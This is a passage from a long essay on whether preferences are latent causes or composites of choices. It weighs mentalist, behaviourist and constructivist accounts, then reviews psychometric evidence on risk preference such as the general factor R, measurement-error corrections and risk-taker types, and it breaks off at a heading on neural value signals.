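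The most useful intervention is to force some choices for a while and watch the rest. For example, Ruth's employer might make her attend a weekly team lunch and share an office. If a stable preference causes her choices, her other choices should stay as solitary as before, and she should go back to eating alone when the rule ends. If her choices instead form a network in which they influence one another, they may all change. In a very large network with a total coupling of 1.155, where people remake each choice from time to time in light of the others, forcing about 3 per cent of the choices towards company is enough to shift the rest. At a total coupling of 2, it takes about 16 per cent. After such a shift, Ruth stays sociable when the rule ends, because the new pattern supports itself just as the old one did.

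The exact percentages depend on how the influence works, which we can't infer from the distribution of choices. *Interpreting the Ising Model* (2021) explains that versions of the model with identical probabilities can imply different dynamics, depending on whether researchers code the two options as −1 and 1 or as 0 and 1. With the second coding, only choices coded 1 influence the others, so a sociable choice might stop encouraging quiet ones without encouraging other sociable ones.

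Researchers could also compare choices before they have had time to affect one another. If school leavers pick their first flat, first holiday and usual café table in the same week, a common preference should make these choices correlate from the start. If the correlations arise because one choice influences another, they should start near zero and grow over the years, although childhood habits may already have linked some of the choices.

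If forced choices do affect the others, the influence may still pass through a preference. Ruth's flat might give her a general taste for quiet, which then changes her choices of holidays and tables. In that case, the effects should be proportional to the loadings. If the flat instead affects her choice of holidays directly, and the holidays affect her choice of table, the flat should have no effect on the table once the holidays are fixed.

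## Which model do the main accounts of preference imply?

Most of the debate about what preferences are has been in economics and philosophy, where hardly anyone uses the words "reflective" and "formative". But the accounts differ over whether preferences depend on observables or observables depend on preferences, so most of them imply one of the two models or a mixture. Which model applies also depends on the observables in question, because a preference can be reflective with respect to a person's choices and formative with respect to the reasons behind them.

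### Preferences as mental states

According to *mentalism*, preferences are mental states that help to cause choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, a leading mentalist, holds that economists use "preference" to mean a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks options, and subjective because it ranks them as the person understands them. It is total because everything that influences the person's choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so through the ranking. The ranking can still be ill-informed or rest on a whim.

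This account implies a reflective model with choices as the indicators, but a preference leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs. Ruth may prefer the mountain hut to a lake cabin and still book the cabin because she wrongly believes the hut is closed. A researcher who doesn't know she believed this has to leave the effect of that belief in the error term.

The word "total" also changes what counts as Ruth's preference. On Hausman's account, when she moved to the free flat above the bar, she preferred that flat, since a total evaluation includes the rent. We could say that she preferred quiet but put up with the noise for the money, but on his account her liking for quiet is only a partial evaluation, one of several considerations that went into her preference between the flats.

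Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism by appealing to ordinary scientific practice. They argue that nearly every economic theory of decisions includes something that plays the role of preferences, and that scientists normally accept, at least provisionally, that whatever their best theories posit is real. Since the role of preferences is to motivate actions, and motivating actions is a sign of a mental state, they conclude that economists should treat preferences as mental states.

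The argument is weakest when someone's choices are perfectly consistent and involve no risk. Exactly one ranking then fits the choices, and Dietrich and List concede that whether it is anything more than the choices may be mainly a metaphysical question. Anyone can compute the ranking from the choices, so it could just as well be a composite of them.

They think the difference matters in less tidy cases, such as Amartya Sen's polite dinner guest. At home he would take the largest apple, but when his host offers a large, a medium and a small one, he takes the medium one. If only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices. He may be following a rule of politeness, or he may want the other guests to think well of him. These explanations can imply the same choices at the table, and therefore the same composite of those choices,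 but different answers if we ask him for his reasons, or different behaviour when nobody is watching.

### Preferences as patterns in choices

*Behaviourism* about preference goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 tried to derive the theory of consumer demand from choices without mentioning utility. Dietrich and List point out that "revealed preference" has come to stand for two claims. One is that choices are the only evidence economists should use, which a mentalist could accept. The other is that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices. On the second claim, "Ruth prefers the hut to the cabin" means only that she chooses the hut, or would choose it, when both are on offer, so her preference is a composite of her choices.

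Critics reply that choices alone don't determine the preference. In *Preferences* (2019), Guala gives the example of two men who eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but believes it is closed. If we know only where they ate, we will attribute the same preference to both.

Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) answers that economists need to be mentalist only about the options, not about the preferences. They should describe the options as the agent sees them, which means that Tony was choosing among restaurants other than Vesuvio. Hausman objects that the two men then make different choices, and that nobody can observe what either chose. In measurement terms, the components of the composite have become latent variables, which researchers must infer before combining them.

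In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) adds that an agent has countless beliefs about each option, and economists need to know which ones to include. Thoma's rule is to include a feature if the agent would choose differently depending on whether she believed it was present. Beck argues that these are just the features her preferences respond to, so the rule uses information about what motivates her without calling it that. This undermines the claim that Thoma's method can do without such information, but it doesn't show that preferences are mental states.

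The other main objection is that a pattern in choices can't cause the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that critics rely on the wrong view of explanation. On the *unificationist* view, we explain facts by bringing many of them under a few patterns. "She prefers quiet" would explain why Ruth chose the corner table by showing that this choice fits the same pattern as her choices of flat and mountain hut. This is a legitimate kind of explanation, but it works equally well whether the pattern comes from a common cause or from choices that influence one another, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if somebody changed one of the choices.

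Beck examines a causal version of the defence, using an axiom of the standard theory of choice under risk. According to the axiom, if someone prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers a coin toss that may win her coffee to one that may win her tea. A behaviourist could take this to mean that the first choice causes the second. Suppose we make the person's hand land on the tea without changing anything else. Beck compares this to a scene in the film *Duck Soup* in which a lemonade vendor keeps reaching for his own hat and getting someone else's. Whatever made her want coffee is still there, so she will still pick the coin toss for coffee. The two choices are effects of the same "black box", as in a reflective model.

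Beck concludes that a behaviourist who wants one choice to determine the other would have to deny that any underlying mechanism causes choices. That conclusion holds only if the first choice fully determines the second, whereas in a network model an earlier choice can have a modest influence alongside other causes. Still, the thought experiment shows that a summary of choices alone gives no reason to expect the second choice to follow the first when someone interferes.

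Behaviourists can also count hypothetical choices, as Thoma does. "Prefers quiet" then summarises what Ruth would choose across many situations, most of which will never arise. Hausman objects that Ruth's present readiness to choose the hut, if she came to believe it was available, is already a mentalist preference. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, argues conversely that the functionalist's mental states reduce to such dispositions, and sees no sharp line between the two views.

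If so, the two camps may agree about everything Ruth would do but could still disagree about why an economist can learn her hypothetical choices from her actual ones. Economists usually use observed choices to estimate a utility function, which assigns a number to each option, and then use that function to predict other choices. This works only if some choices carry information about others. A common cause would explain why they do, while defining preference as a composite of choices leaves the explanation open.

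### From considerations to choices

A total preference also has its own causes. Ruth's preference between two flats depends on how quiet, light and cheap they are. Hausman argued that people could have a complete and consistent ranking only if they had somehow weighed all such considerations against one another. In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) took this claim to commit economists to a theory of how people form preferences. He argued that economics doesn't need the kind of explicit definition Hausman wants, and that the theory that uses the word "preference" can fix its meaning.

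Hausman has replied that he never meant to give economists a theory of how people form preferences. Nobody has a complete ranking of all options, and economists attribute one to people as an idealisation. By calling preferences total, he means only that other influences on choice work through them. He thinks economists still need to be clear about this, because they also need preferences over things no individual chooses. For example, someone's vote depends on who they want to win, but no single voter chooses the winner.

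Angner is probably right that economists can predict a great deal without a definition. But Hausman's claim that other influences work through the preference has consequences that we can test. Suppose Ruth scores each flat from 0 to 10 for quiet, light and price, with a high price score for a low rent, and combines the scores into an overall evaluation V:

V = 0.5·quiet + 0.3·light + 0.2·price

A flat on the lane with scores of 9, 4 and 6 gets 6.9, and a flat by the river with scores of 6, 9 and 4 gets 6.5, so Ruth prefers the lane flat. If the lane flat's rent rises and its price score drops from 6 to 3, its total falls to 6.3 and she prefers the river flat. She should then be more likely to click on the advertisement for the river flat, book a viewing there and sign that lease.

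V is formative with respect to the considerations because it is just their weighted sum, and reflective with respect to these choices because it causes them. Psychometricians call this structure a MIMIC ("multiple indicators, multiple causes") model.

Ruth's reactions to a flat can be redundant even when the scores that determine its V are not. Suppose the three scores are independent across the flats on the market and follow normal distributions with equal variances. Ruth's verdict on a flat is whether its V is above average. Suppose also that each of her reactions, such as whether she saves the advertisement or recommends the flat to a friend, matches her verdict 80 per cent of the time, and that the mismatches are independent. The table shows how often an observer can correctly guess the verdict.

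| What the observer knows about a flat | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Price score only | 61% |
| Light score only | 66% |
| Light and price scores | 70% |
| Quiet score only | 80% |
| One of Ruth's reactions | 80% |
| 15 of her reactions | 99.6% |

One of Ruth's reactions is as informative about her verdict as the quiet score is. Further reactions are evidence of the same verdict, while light and price each contribute something different. So her verdict is a good natural latent over her reactions, but it fails both the redundancy and mediation conditions over the considerations, as the majority verdict on independent choices did.

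The MIMIC model is also open to a version of VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test, with the considerations as the outside variables. If consideration j influences choice i only through V, the size of its effect is the loading of that choice times the weight of that consideration:

effect of j on i = λ_i·w_j

The effect of a point of quiet must then be two and a half times the effect of a point of price for every kind of choice. Three considerations and four kinds of choice give 12 effects, which the model has to explain with six free parameters (three weights and four loadings, less one because the scale of V is arbitrary), so the data could contradict it in six ways. If quiet mattered most for which flats Ruth visits and price mattered most for which lease she signs, no single V could explain both.

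Even if the proportions were right, V might not be a separate state of mind. The considerations could influence every choice directly, with effects in the same proportions, and the data would be identical. Thoma takes a view of this kind in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. In her example, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her liking for coffee and her wish to be calm are real mental states, but she may never form the further attitude of preferring coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings. Thoma therefore thinks that even those who explain choices by everyday psychology should treat preference as a pattern in choices.

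Beck replies that a mentalist can identify the preference with the whole mechanism that leads to coffee on some days and tea on others, whether or not the woman is aware of it. Attributing the preference to her then rules out simpler mechanisms, such as one that always leads to coffee, but it doesn't show that the mechanism contains one overall evaluation. Finding that out would take an experiment that, like the meditation course, changes the evaluation but not the considerations.

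Sometimes choices show that there is no such evaluation. Guala describes a buyer comparing three cars:

- X is the most comfortable, followed by Y and then Z.
- Z is the fastest, followed by X and then Y.
- Y has the best price, followed by Z and then X.

To save effort, the buyer picks whichever car is better on more considerations. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. A score like V can't produce this cycle, because if X scores higher than Y and Y higher than Z, then X scores higher than Z. The considerations explain all three choices but don't combine into a single ranking of the cars.

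### One disposition with many mechanisms

Guala rejects both behaviourism and mentalism. He regards preferences as *belief-dependent dispositions*. Just as salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, a person who prefers Vesuvio has a disposition to go there in certain circumstances, including the belief that it is open. This disposition must have what Guala calls a causal basis, something about the person that produces it. But the basis can differ between cases, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*. Biologists and economists attribute preferences to hermit crabs, households and committees as well as to individuals. For example, hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala doubts that one psychological theory could explain all of these preferences.

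Dietrich and List accept that many different physical states can underlie the same preference, and see this as a strength of mentalism. We can predict that a cat will come to the kitchen if we know that it wants food and believes there is some there, even if we know nothing about its neurons. Guala agrees that such explanations are useful but would not call a committee's preference mental. This disagreement is largely about what psychology should cover, and it doesn't settle which measurement model is right. A reflective model requires a common cause, but that cause can be something non-mental, such as a thermostat setting that produces many hours of heating.

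A person's choices can have a common cause even if the mechanisms behind them vary, so multiple realisability is not in itself a problem for the reflective model. The temperature of a gas, for example, is a natural latent even though an enormous number of molecular arrangements are compatible with the same temperature.

Suppose the basis differs between people but stays the same within each person. Half the people in Ruth's town choose quiet places because noise bothers them, and the other half because they are shy. Each person's choices still have a common cause. If noise sensitivity and shyness affect the choices in the same proportions, a single variable can describe everyone. If not, a single-variable model of the whole population may fail. Suppose the loadings for flat, holiday, table and train seat are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6 for people who dislike noise, and 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6 for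 shy people. If the two groups have the same averages, the flat and the table correlate at 0.27 in the whole town and all other pairs at 0.36. Two of the tetrad products are then 0.130 and the third is 0.097, so a one-factor model fails for the town although it is right for every individual. Researchers could detect this and study the groups separately.

The basis can also change within one person. In another of Guala's examples, Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, he felt sick at the thought. The second time, he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza. By the third time, refusing had become a habit. Guala infers that the same preference had three different mechanisms. The illness and the traces it left in Tony are still plausibly a common cause of all three refusals. But the habit could come from the earlier refusals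 themselves. The third refusal would then be partly an effect of the first two, and accounting for the illness alone wouldn't make the three independent.

Committees are a harder case. Guala imagines three professors ranking candidates for a job:

- The first prefers Smith to Jones and Jones to Brown.
- The second prefers Brown to Smith and Smith to Jones.
- The third prefers Jones to Brown and Brown to Smith.

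If the three professors vote on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The professors' rankings are common causes of all three results, but the committee has no overall ranking that could be the single latent variable of a reflective model. The professors' votes and the university's rules make up the committee's preference.

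Multiple realisability alone doesn't defeat the reflective reading. In the simplest cases, it only means that the common cause of an agent's choices differs from person to person. The reflective reading fails when different choices by the same agent depend on different things, or when the agent's considerations lead to choices without combining into one evaluation. Either could happen without multiple realisability, in a single person with a single kind of brain.

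### Preferences constructed on request

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked to choose or judge, rather than reporting a ready-made one, and that the way they are asked affects the result. He and Sarah Lichtenstein collected much of the evidence in their 2006 book *The Construction of Preference*. Their best-known finding involves pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet but name a higher selling price for the riskier one. Psychologists usually explain this *preference reversal* partly by saying that asking for a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

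We can imagine a similar reversal in Ruth's case. When she chooses between flats, she uses the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for quiet, light and price. When an agent asks what fee she would pay him to secure each flat, she thinks more about money and uses 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A quiet, expensive flat with scores of 9, 5 and 3 totals 6.6 when she chooses and 4.8 when she names a fee. A noisier, cheaper flat with scores of 5, 5 and 9 totals 5.8 and 7.0. She would choose the quiet flat but offer a higher fee for the cheaper one. The MIMIC model rules this out because it requires the ratio between the effects of quiet and price to be the same for every response.

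Such reversals don't make Ruth's answers arbitrary. If quiet, light and price are independent and equally variable across flats, the evaluations behind her choices and her fees correlate at 0.76. But if Alice sees only the choices, Bob sees only the fees, and each infers whether Ruth rates a flat above average, they will agree about only 78 per cent of flats, however many responses they collect. Both kinds of response reflect her concern for quiet, light and price rather than one finished evaluation. Slovic's view thus suggests a formative model for each response and leaves open whether the underlying concerns are stable.

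Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher, argued in 2008 that people can have *inherent preferences*, including for things they have never tried. He accepted that people construct many of their answers. But he thought that much of the evidence for this reflects how hard people find it to judge isolated values and trade-offs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparison is at hand. The title of his article refers to a "medium" pillow. Few people could tell from the label whether they would like one, but they might know after sleeping on it for a night.

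Simonson holds that people's reactions after trying something should indicate an inherent preference better than their answers beforehand. Ruth's guess about a silent retreat may depend on how the brochure describes it, while her mood after a week there may depend mainly on how much she likes silence. The two views are therefore largely compatible, since construction may explain how people answer unfamiliar questions, and stable likings may explain what they enjoy and return to. But enjoyment is not a total preference, because Ruth could love the retreat and still decide it costs too much.

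### True preferences and welfare

Economists also use preferences to judge which policies make people better off, and the contrast between mentalism and behaviourism may look different in that use. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) distinguishes a reading on which utilities are psychologically real from one on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. Dietrich and List report that he finds the first suitable for explaining choices and the second for advising people how to choose.

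Many behavioural economists try to recover the preferences that people would act on if they made no mistakes. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in 2016 as *preference purification*. They argued that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices. In measurement theory terms, this view of the person is a reflective model in which the true preference is the latent variable and biases are part of the error.

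Their main objection is that psychology gives no reason to expect such an inner agent. Suppose Ruth chooses whichever of two flats she views first. An economist may call the effect of viewing order a bias and ask which flat she truly prefers. But Ruth could reason perfectly and still feel more attached to whichever flat she saw first, in which case correct reasoning wouldn't tell her which one she truly prefers. Averaging her choices over both orders would give a definite answer, but that answer would be a composite constructed by the economist.

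Hausman replied that economists can correct people's preferences without assuming that each person has an inner rational agent. This is most convincing for mistakes about facts. If Ruth signs a lease without knowing that the city is about to build a motorway next door, we can reasonably say that she would have chosen otherwise had she known. But the reply changes the model. If a purified preference is whatever she would choose with full information, it is a summary of hypothetical choices and no longer a hidden cause of her actual choice. Economists still have to decide which hypothetical conditions count.

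In a 2009 article, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoided hidden preferences. They count x as unambiguously better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances, including features that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which she sees the options. If Ruth picks the lane flat when she sees the two flats in one order and the river flat when she sees them in the other, neither is unambiguously better for her.

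The relation can leave many options unranked, but it can't contain a cycle. Suppose X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X, and a person is offered all three. She can't choose any of them, because a better one is always available. But she has to choose something, so at least one of the three comparisons must be false. Guala's car buyer, for example, would have to pick one car, and that choice would cancel one of the pairwise results.

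This relation is formative in the strictest sense, because choices determine it by a fixed rule. The rule requires unanimity, so a single contrary choice can change the result. Suppose Ruth chooses between the lane and the river 20 times and picks the river once. If Alice sees ten of these choices and Bob sees the other ten, only one of them sees the exception, so they will disagree about whether the lane is unambiguously better. More data can make the problem worse. If each choice has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a slip, a majority rule would barely be affected, but the chance of seeing no slip falls from 37 per cent in 100 choices to less than 1 per cent in 500.

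Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to set aside choices that people made under a misunderstanding, and to use evidence other than choices to identify those misunderstandings. This makes the relation more useful, but the economist must again decide what counts as a mistake. An economist who dismisses Ruth's one choice of the river as a slip needs a reason to think that the other 19 show what she wants. The most natural reason would be that the 19 choices have a common cause that the slip doesn't share.

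## Do different measures of one preference behave like effects of one cause?

To find out whether someone's choices have a common cause, researchers need many different measures of the same preference in the same people. The best data of this kind concern risk preference, a person's appetite for risk. Economists usually mean variation in monetary outcomes when they speak of risk, while psychologists often mean behaviour that could do harm. Between them they have developed three kinds of measure:

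- *Self-reports* ask people how willing they are to take risks, either in general or in a particular situation, such as white-water rafting.
- *Behavioural tasks* ask people to choose between lotteries or play a game, usually for real money.
- *Frequency measures* ask how often people do risky things, such as smoking or gambling.

We could measure Ruth's preference for quiet by asking how much she likes silence, finding out how much we have to pay her to sit in a noisy room, and counting her evenings out last month. If one preference causes all three results, people who show a strong preference for quiet on one measure should tend to show it on the others.

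### The general factor R

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 measures of risk preference to 1,507 healthy young adults in Basel and Berlin. The measures were 22 self-reports, nine measures from eight behavioural tasks, and eight frequency measures. Each participant spent a day in the laboratory and started with a bonus of 15 Swiss francs or 10 euros, which they could double or lose through their choices in the tasks.

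After controlling for age, sex and city, the researchers found an average correlation of 0.20 between self-reports, 0.18 between frequency measures, and only 0.08 between behavioural tasks. They also ranked all participants on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. If the measures agreed, some people would have very high averages and others very low ones. For the tasks, the averages were bunched almost as closely as averages of random ranks would be.

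The researchers then fitted a *bifactor model*, which explains each measure by one factor that can affect all the measures and by specific factors that affect only some of them. For a measure with one specific factor, the equation is

x_i = λ_i·R + μ_i·F + ε_i

where R is the general factor, F is the specific factor and μ_i (mu) is the loading on F. All the factors are uncorrelated with one another. The model had seven specific factors, for risks to health, financial risks, recreation, impulsivity, traffic, work and lotteries.

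Together, the factors explained 31 per cent of the variance in the measures. R accounted for 61 per cent of that, or about 19 per cent of all the variance. Similar models explain at least half of the variance in intelligence tests. R was important for several self-reports and frequency measures, but it explained little or none of the variance in the tasks. When the researchers raised the minimum loading for including a measure, only 13 measures remained, none of them from a task. That smaller model explained 53 per cent of the variance, and R accounted for half of that.

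Six months later, 109 participants took all the measures again. Their R scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.85, compared with averages of 0.68 for individual self-reports, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for tasks. Frey and colleagues conclude that R looks like a stable trait. They note that combining measures doesn't automatically make a score more stable, because the lottery factor was not much more stable than the individual lottery tasks.

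This is good evidence that R is not a passing mood, but a composite can be just as stable. The sum of Ruth's shoe size and her house number would probably be the same in six months, even though the sum doesn't cause either number.

### Which measures can replace which?

The average correlations allow a rough estimate of how redundant the measures are. Suppose Alice adds up n standardised measures and Bob adds up m others. If the average correlation is r_A among Alice's measures, r_B among Bob's and r_AB between hers and his, their totals correlate at

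n·m·r_AB / √([n + n(n − 1)·r_A]·[m + m(m − 1)·r_B])

Each of them then judges whether a person takes more risks than average. The table shows how often they would agree if the totals followed a normal distribution.

| Alice's measures | Bob's measures | Average correlation between single measures | Correlation between totals | People about whom they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 self-reports | The other 11 self-reports | 0.20 | 0.73 | 76% |
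| 4 frequency measures | The other 4 frequency measures | 0.18 | 0.47 | 65% |
| 4 task measures | The other 5 task measures | 0.08 | 0.28 | 59% |
| All self-reports | All frequency measures | 0.13 | 0.50 | 67% |
| All self-reports | All task measures | 0.06 | 0.29 | 59% |
| All frequency measures | All task measures | 0.03 | 0.13 | 54% |

Half of the self-reports can replace the other half reasonably well, but the tasks can't replace the self-reports and can barely replace one another. Someone who knew only how people behaved in the tasks would do little better than chance at guessing who takes more risks in everyday life.

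R is therefore fairly redundant if each group contains plenty of self-reports. If one group contains only tasks, R is far from redundant, because the tasks contain almost no information about R. Mediation also depends on the grouping. If both groups include questions about health, they share the specific factor for health risks as well as R, so a natural latent over them would have to include both.

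A single measure can sometimes be a fair substitute for the whole set. A short questionnaire about health risks correlated with R at 0.79 and so accounts for 62 per cent of its variance. A single question about willingness to take risks in general correlated at 0.57 and accounts for 32 per cent. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same answers went into computing R.

The results are a problem for economists who prefer real choices to self-reports because self-reports have no consequences for the person giving them. If a preference is a composite of choices, these economists have to say which choices, since a composite of laboratory choices is almost unrelated to a composite of smoking, drinking and gambling.

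### Are the tasks just noisy?

A raw score in a task may depend on things other than risk preference, such as how quickly someone learns the rules. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these influences, using the same participants. They modeled how people make decisions in each task and compared the models' parameters as well as the raw scores. The Basel-Berlin Risk Study reports that people used very different strategies but did not differ systematically, and that even the parameters were inconsistent across tasks.

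Another possible explanation is that the tasks do measure the same preference, but with so much random error that it hardly shows. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed a correction for this, which requires researchers to measure the same thing twice in slightly different ways. If the errors are unrelated, they don't affect the covariance between two different measures, but they inflate the variance of each, which makes the correlation too low. The correlation between duplicates shows how much of the variance is not error. In the simplest case, the corrected correlation is

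r_corrected = r / √(q_x·q_y)

where q_x is the correlation between the two versions of measure x, and q_y is the same for y.

Gillen and colleagues used surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology and found that the results of three classic experiments changed substantially after correction for measurement error. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Econographics*, put the correlation between duplicate measures in those surveys at around 0.65. The correction would multiply a typical correlation by 1/0.65, or about 1.5, raising 0.30 to 0.46. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, name measurement error as a possible reason why studies have found mixed links between risk aversion and behaviour outside the laboratory.

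In the Basel and Berlin data, such a correction still leaves the correlations between tasks low. Dividing the average correlation between tasks (0.08) by their average stability over six months (0.46) gives only 0.17. Even that is probably too high, because the calculation treats any real change in people over those months as error. When Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, all the correlations rose, but the gap between tasks and the other measures remained. Some of the tasks were so unreliable that the corrected correlations couldn't be trusted in a factor analysis.

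The newest and largest study gives stronger support to the noise explanation, at least among the tasks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, gathered data from long-running surveys of 579,114 people. The 65,432 correlations between different measures averaged only 0.17. The average was 0.41 among self-reports, 0.21 among frequency measures, 0.20 among tasks, and around 0.1 or lower between measures of different kinds.

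They also estimated *reliability*, the share of the differences between people that is not due to random error, at 0.61 for self-reports, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for tasks. If we put these averages into the formula, the correlation between tasks rises from 0.20 to 0.80, while a correlation of 0.1 between a task and a self-report rises only to 0.26. This calculation is crude because the averages come from different sets of measures. But it suggests that random error can hide most of what tasks have in common without explaining why tasks and self-reports disagree.

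The corrected figure of 0.80 is much higher than the 0.17 from Basel and Berlin, probably because the tasks differed. Nearly all the survey tasks involved financial decisions such as investing, gambling or buying insurance, whereas the Basel and Berlin tasks also included pumping up a simulated balloon and reacting to traffic scenes. Even in Basel and Berlin, the lottery tasks had enough in common to form a specific factor. So similar tasks may well have a common cause, though perhaps one that affects little besides lotteries.

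Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main problem. Reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the correlations. Whether two measures concerned the same area of life explained 11.2 per cent, and whether they were of the same kind explained 7.5 per cent. This fits the crude calculation if most pairs of measures have little in common, because removing noise would then barely raise their correlations.

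Some of the remaining disagreement may have nothing to do with preferences. How often people drive dangerously depends on whether they have a car, and how much they smoke depends on addiction. The prizes may also have been too small for people to take the tasks seriously, although self-reports agree with one another without any prizes. And if people construct their preferences when asked, tasks with different instructions may lead them to construct different ones.

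### Four types of risk taker

A general factor places everyone on one scale, but people may also differ in which risks they take. In *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference*, Frey, Duncan and Weber (2020) analysed 3,123 American adults' answers to a 30-item questionnaire about ethical, financial, health, social and recreational risks. A model with only a general factor explained 19 per cent of the variance and fitted badly. The bifactor model they preferred explained 44 per cent. The general factor, R, accounted for 38 per cent of that explained variance, and six specific factors accounted for the rest.

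They then looked for groups of people with similar scores on all seven factors. Four groups were robust and together covered 66 per cent of the participants:

- The "cautious" (21 per cent) avoid most risks but are about average for social and ethical ones.
- "Recreational adventurers" (18 per cent) are cautious in general but take risks for fun.
- "Financial gamblers" (15 per cent) like to invest and gamble but look after their health.
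- "Daredevils" (13 per cent) take more risks than average in most areas, but not in investment, and they avoid social risks.

If these types are real, we can't substitute one area of life for another when we measure someone's risk preference. An observer who asked only about dangerous sports might confuse an adventurer with a daredevil, while one who asked only about health might confuse the adventurer with a cautious person. Questions about a single area are therefore not always enough to identify someone's type, though different groups of questions might each reveal it if each group covered several areas.

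The types don't show that risk-taking has different causes in different groups. As with the Big Five, a statistical model can describe the same people using either types or continuous dimensions. A third of the participants also didn't clearly fit any of the four types. The data are all self-reports, so they can't explain why self-reports and tasks disagree.

### Several preferences at once

Economists often give each preference its own parameter, such as one number for risk aversion and another for generosity. Chapman and colleagues examined whether people's choices divide up this way. They gave a paid survey to a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, with eight measures of social preferences, nine of attitudes to risk and uncertainty, three of overconfidence and one of patience. They measured many of these twice to correct the correlations for measurement error.

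Six components were enough to summarise the 21 measures. One combined altruism, trust and two measures of returning favours. The correlations among these four ranged from 0.34 to 0.86, roughly as we would expect if a single generous disposition caused all four. Another combined punishing people who betray trust with punishing people who show it. These two correlated at 0.43, although they seem to express opposite values.

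But some clusters that economists might expect did not appear. Most strikingly, the measures of risk aversion did not form a single component, even though they all concerned lotteries. One component included the lowest price at which people would sell a lottery ticket and the sure amounts they considered as good as various lotteries. Another included the highest price they would pay for a ticket and how large a prize had to be before they considered a lottery as good as a sure amount. The two groups of measures were largely independent.

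Random error can't easily explain this. The two versions of the selling price correlated at 0.70 and the two versions of the buying price at 0.75, so people answered each question fairly consistently. Cognitive ability was related to the component with the buying price but not to the one with the selling price, which would be surprising if a single aversion to risk caused both. If preferences for quiet work the same way, Ruth might demand more than Tom to give up a quiet flat but offer less than he would to get one.

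Other expected connections were also missing:

- Several standard theories imply that generous people should also dislike inequality. But giving money away correlated at only 0.25 with a dislike of having more than others, and at −0.04 with a dislike of having less. The two dislikes instead shared a component with the buying price.
- Economists often distinguish between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. But aversion to unknown probabilities went together with aversion to compound lotteries, in which people could in principle work out the probabilities.
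- Patience did not have a component of its own. This is weaker evidence, because the survey had only one measure of patience and therefore couldn't have found a cluster of them.

The method also limits what we can infer about causes from the six components. Principal components are weighted sums of the measures, chosen to summarise as much of the variance as possible, so they are composites by construction. The survey shows that six components summarise people's answers well. A separate cause behind each component would explain why the answers cluster, but the analysis doesn't test for one.

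### What a general factor cannot show

*Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) defines *convergent validity* as the degree to which different measures capture a common underlying trait. In practice, researchers assess it by checking whether the measures correlate. But the correlations behind R could also arise because some risky activities directly lead to others. For example, people who drink more may gamble more and drive more recklessly because they are drunk.

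Even if R reflects a common cause, that cause may be people's self-image rather than a preference for risk. Frey and colleagues suggest that self-reports agree partly because each person recalls the same episodes from their life when answering them. Someone who remembers a motorcycle trip may describe herself as adventurous on every questionnaire. Her self-image would then be the common cause of her answers, whether or not it influences how she invests.

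Some evidence suggests that self-reports reflect more than self-image. In a meta-analysis of impulsivity, a related trait, people's self-descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, while behavioural tasks correlated with those descriptions at only about 0.1. Self-reported impulsivity and self-control also predict outcomes such as drug use and financial security better than tasks do. But friends may have heard about the same events that people base their self-descriptions on, such as a motorcycle trip, so their agreement doesn't prove that a single preference causes both descriptions.

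A general factor also depends on which measures the researchers include. More than half of the measures in Basel and Berlin were self-reports. If the researchers had used 22 lottery tasks and only a few questionnaires, they might have found that the broadest factor was the one for lotteries and called that "general risk preference". Larger samples don't solve this problem, because they only give a more precise estimate of what the chosen measures have in common.

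Finally, R describes differences between people, and a single retest provides very little evidence about changes within any one person. Researchers would learn more by following participants through events that might change their appetite for risk, such as a serious accident or the birth of a child. Suppose a woman became more cautious about driving, money and health after an accident, and each measure changed in proportion to its loading on R. This would be much better evidence that R corresponds to something in her. If she became more cautious only about driving, the accident would have changed her attitude to driving rather than a general preference for risk.

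## Does a value signal in the brain cause choices?

An accident changes many things in a person at once, so it is a crude test of whether a preference is something inside her. Neuroscientists can alter an animal's brain more precisely. If the reflective model is right, some state inside the chooser should vary with how much it wants an option, and changing that state should change the choice.

### One scale for different goods

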